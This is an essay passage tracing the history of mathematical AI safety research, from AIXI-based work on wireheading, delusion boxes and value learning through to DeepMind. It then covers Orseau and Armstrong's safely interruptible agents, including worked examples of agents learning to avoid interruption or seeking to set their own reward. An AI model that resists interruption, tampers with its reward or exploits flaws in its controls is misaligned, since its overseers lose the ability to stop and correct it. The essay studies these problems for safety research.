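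The prizes show that a small community valued the work, but not that it accepted the warnings. Goertzel, one of the founders of the conference series, had rejected the Singularity Institute's case for alarm in an essay excerpted on LessWrong as *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*. As he reconstructed it, the argument was that advanced AI without a provably safe design would probably improve itself very quickly, and that the result would resemble a random choice from all possible minds, most of which would not keep humans around. Goertzel thought the argument made sense given its premises, but he didn't accept them.

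### Did the work make risk publishable?

In 2012 Hibbard credited three papers from the 2011 conference with using the mathematics of rational agents to show how AI might defy its designers. Given where these researchers' papers appeared, it would be an overstatement to say that they turned fears about AI into publishable mathematics.

| Where it appeared | Work |
|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2011 | The delusion box, self-modification and Dewey's value learner |
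| AGI conference, 2012 | Orseau and Ring's two papers on embedded agents and Hibbard's two papers on safe design |
| *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, 2012 | Hibbard's model-based utility functions |
| AGI conference, 2014 | Fallenstein and Soares on self-reference |
| Conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory, 2011 and 2013 | Knowledge-seeking agents |
| *Theoretical Computer Science*, 2014 | The journal version of Orseau's 2011 paper on knowledge-seeking agents |

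The papers that learning theorists accepted proved that curious agents learn well, a result that is interesting whether or not AI is dangerous. But nearly all the work on wireheading, values and self-modification appeared in venues whose readers already took general AI seriously. Mathematical work on machine ethics was not entirely new. Hibbard noted that a 2005 symposium on the subject had included some, though it dealt almost exclusively with AI based on logic rather than learning.

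Before 2015, the people who cited this work were mostly close to it. Hutter cited both of Ring and Orseau's 2011 papers in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. Bostrom, who directed the institute where Dewey worked, presented Dewey's value learner in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which reached a far larger audience than any of the original papers. There is little sign that mainstream machine-learning researchers took up the results in those years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose authors included researchers at Google and OpenAI, helped bring the subject to their attention in 2016.

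MIRI used the results but did not centre its argument on them. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) asked readers to imagine an all-powerful genie that will enforce any moral theory they give it, exactly and for ever. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with tiny minds that each replay a single pleasant experience. They cited Dewey, Ring and Orseau, and Hibbard in footnotes, mainly to explain why they were not discussing reinforcement learners. A reinforcement learner might wirehead, they wrote, and might never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware.

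The second point was too reassuring. A reward maximiser's engineers could improve its hardware for it, and an agent can learn to protect the machine it runs on without knowing that its thoughts depend on that machine.

In another footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm used research that had grown out of Universal AI to argue against the Legg–Hutter measure, Universal AI's definition of intelligence. That measure counts only reward, and they wanted one that also covered goals about the state of the world. They cited Dewey, and Ring and Orseau, as having argued that reinforcement learners could not have such goals.

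### Exploratory engineering

In September 2014, Muehlhauser and Hibbard presented the work to a general audience of computer scientists in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. MIRI's blog post announcing the article, *New paper* (2014), called the magazine the world's most-read peer-reviewed computer science publication. The article ran as a Viewpoint, an opinion piece, so its publication does not mean that referees had accepted the underlying mathematical results.

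Muehlhauser and Hibbard began with the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated programs lost $440 million in one day in 2012. Engineers can test or formally verify such systems, but only once they have a particular system to examine. Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted to predict the behaviour of whole classes of machines before anyone built them.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard borrowed the term "exploratory engineering" from Eric Drexler, who used it for working out what known physical laws would allow future engineers to build. In 1959, for example, the physicist Richard Feynman argued that an entire encyclopedia could fit on the head of a pin, long before anyone had the tools to do it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard also pointed to Butler Lampson's 1973 paper on the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on. A program with no permission to send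 messages might still leak a secret by making the computer run slower or faster in a prearranged pattern. Lampson's theoretical paper drew attention to the problem, and security researchers went on to study it.

The comparison with Lampson is better than the one with Feynman. Feynman could rely on well-tested physics, but there is no equally well-tested law that advanced AI will maximise expected utility. Lampson identified a way that systems could fail, and engineers could check whether theirs did. The article also overstated some of the research, saying that Ring and Orseau, and separately Dewey, "showed" how AIXI-like agents would behave, although neither paper gave full proofs.

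### What can an impossible agent teach?

Many people doubted that a theoretical machine that nobody could build would teach them much about real machines. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Hutter suggested that his theory could help determine whether a superintelligence would like drugs, reproduce or commit suicide. A sceptical writer in The New Atlantis (2009) complained of "various absurdities of the formalism itself" but didn't explain what they were.

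A more precise objection is that AIXI's behaviour may depend on its unlimited resources. A real machine considers far fewer hypotheses and can't search every plan, so it may never find the strategies that AIXI finds.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard agreed that AIXI itself was not a proper subject for exploratory engineering because no computer could run it, and they proposed to study finite versions instead. But they maintained that the results they described did not depend on infinite computation. Hibbard's model-based agents already used finite programs, and he argued that if the universe is finite, as current physics suggests, such agents can do as well as agents that use Hutter's prior.

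The best reply, which extends Hibbard's remark about the delusion box, is that many of the arguments hold for any prior and any utility function of a given form. Suppose one robot uses the universal prior and another chooses among ten hypotheses written by its engineers. Each can work honestly for a reward of 0.6 or try to set its reward to 1, and gets nothing if the attempt fails. After some experience, the first robot gives the attempt a 70% chance of success and the second gives it 95%. Both will try it, because their expected rewards, 0.7 and 0.95, are more than 0.6. The prior affects the decision only through that probability, and comparing the rewards doesn't require unlimited computing power.

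This reply works even better for Orseau and Ring's theorem about forged memories, which covers every deterministic agent, however simple. It is less helpful for guarantees that an agent will eventually learn the right things, because these usually require the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses, and a finite machine's hypotheses may not include it.

The reply also assumes that the machine maximises expected utility. Turner's objection about trained networks concerns this assumption, and no choice of prior answers it. Engineers can therefore use the theory to work out what to expect if their system is a maximiser, but not whether it is one.

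Legg told Patel that the Legg–Hutter measure was uncomputable and depended on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, which he considered an unresolved problem. He now prefers to compare machines with people, whose intelligence is familiar and known to be powerful. But he still used AIXI to explain current AI, comparing large language models to Solomonoff's predictor, as Genewein and colleagues later did. Kim and Lee claim only that AIXI is a useful theoretical model of powerful goal-driven AI.

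### From AIXI to DeepMind

After 2014, much of this research moved to DeepMind. Orseau joined the company, as did Jan Leike, Tom Everitt and Tor Lattimore, who had all studied under Hutter at the Australian National University. Legg recruited Hutter himself in 2019. Ring co-founded Cogitai, which worked on machines that keep learning from experience. Dewey moved to the foundation Open Philanthropy, where he worked on grants for AI safety.

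Before Hutter left for DeepMind, his university group had made safety a research topic of its own. In 2018 Everitt, Hutter and a colleague published *AGI Safety Literature Review*, which cites Hutter's 2012 paper on both sides of the debate about an intelligence explosion. The review lists the paper among works describing how repeated self-improvement could lead to an explosion, and cites it again for the objection that nobody is sure how to measure intelligence. The review also reports Toby Walsh's argument that speeding up a dog's thoughts would never enable it to beat a decent human at chess, which is close to Hutter's distinction between speed and intelligence.

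### Safely interruptible agents

In 2016 Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute, published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper about controlling AI, at the mainstream Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They wanted a learning agent that would neither resist interruption nor seek it.

One of their examples is a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch more valuable boxes from outside. When it rains, its operators stop it and bring it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay inside, although the operators wanted only to keep it out of the rain.

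Orseau and Armstrong described an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. If π is the agent's own policy and σ is the one its operators impose, the probability of action a after history h becomes

INT(π)(a | h) = θₜ · I(h) · σ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

Here I(h) is the chance that the operators try to interrupt after h, and θₜ is the chance that an attempt at step t takes effect. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that θₜ has to start low enough for the agent to keep learning, then rise towards 1 so that the agent eventually obeys almost every interruption. The agent is safely interruptible if the policy it learns during this process approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions.

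Whether an agent meets this condition can depend on a small detail of how it learns. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.6 if it sorts boxes for two steps. It can instead go outside at the first step, for no reward, and pick up a box at the second, for a reward of 1. Half the time, its operators override the second action and make it come back with nothing.

- Sarsa, a standard learning method, judges an action by what the agent actually does next. It values going outside at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside.
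- Q-learning judges an action by the best thing the agent could do next. It values going outside at 1, so the robot keeps going out, however often people stop it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments whose eight authors included Leike, Everitt, Orseau and Legg, points out that this works only if the operators override the agent's action. If they lock the robot's wheels instead, trying to pick up a box really does fail half the time, so Q-learning will lower its estimate to 0.5 and the robot will stay inside.

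Q-learning passes the test because it assumes that the robot will be free to make the best choice next. This same mistaken assumption is why a Q-learner fails to avoid damaging its own program. An agent that correctly predicted interruptions and sought to maximize reward would have a reason to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to make an uncomputable agent like AIXI safely interruptible in deterministic worlds, but only by changing how it learns and explores.

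Interruptions are harder to handle when several agents learn together, because stopping one affects what the others experience. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility* therefore extends the definition to groups.

Interruptibility has since become a principle for AI agents in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent must not be able to tamper with the controls. It advises developers to place them outside the agent's reasoning loop. This removes the agent's opportunity to resist, whereas Orseau and Armstrong tried to remove its motive. Developers probably need both, because an agent with a motive to resist has reason to exploit any flaw it finds in the controls.
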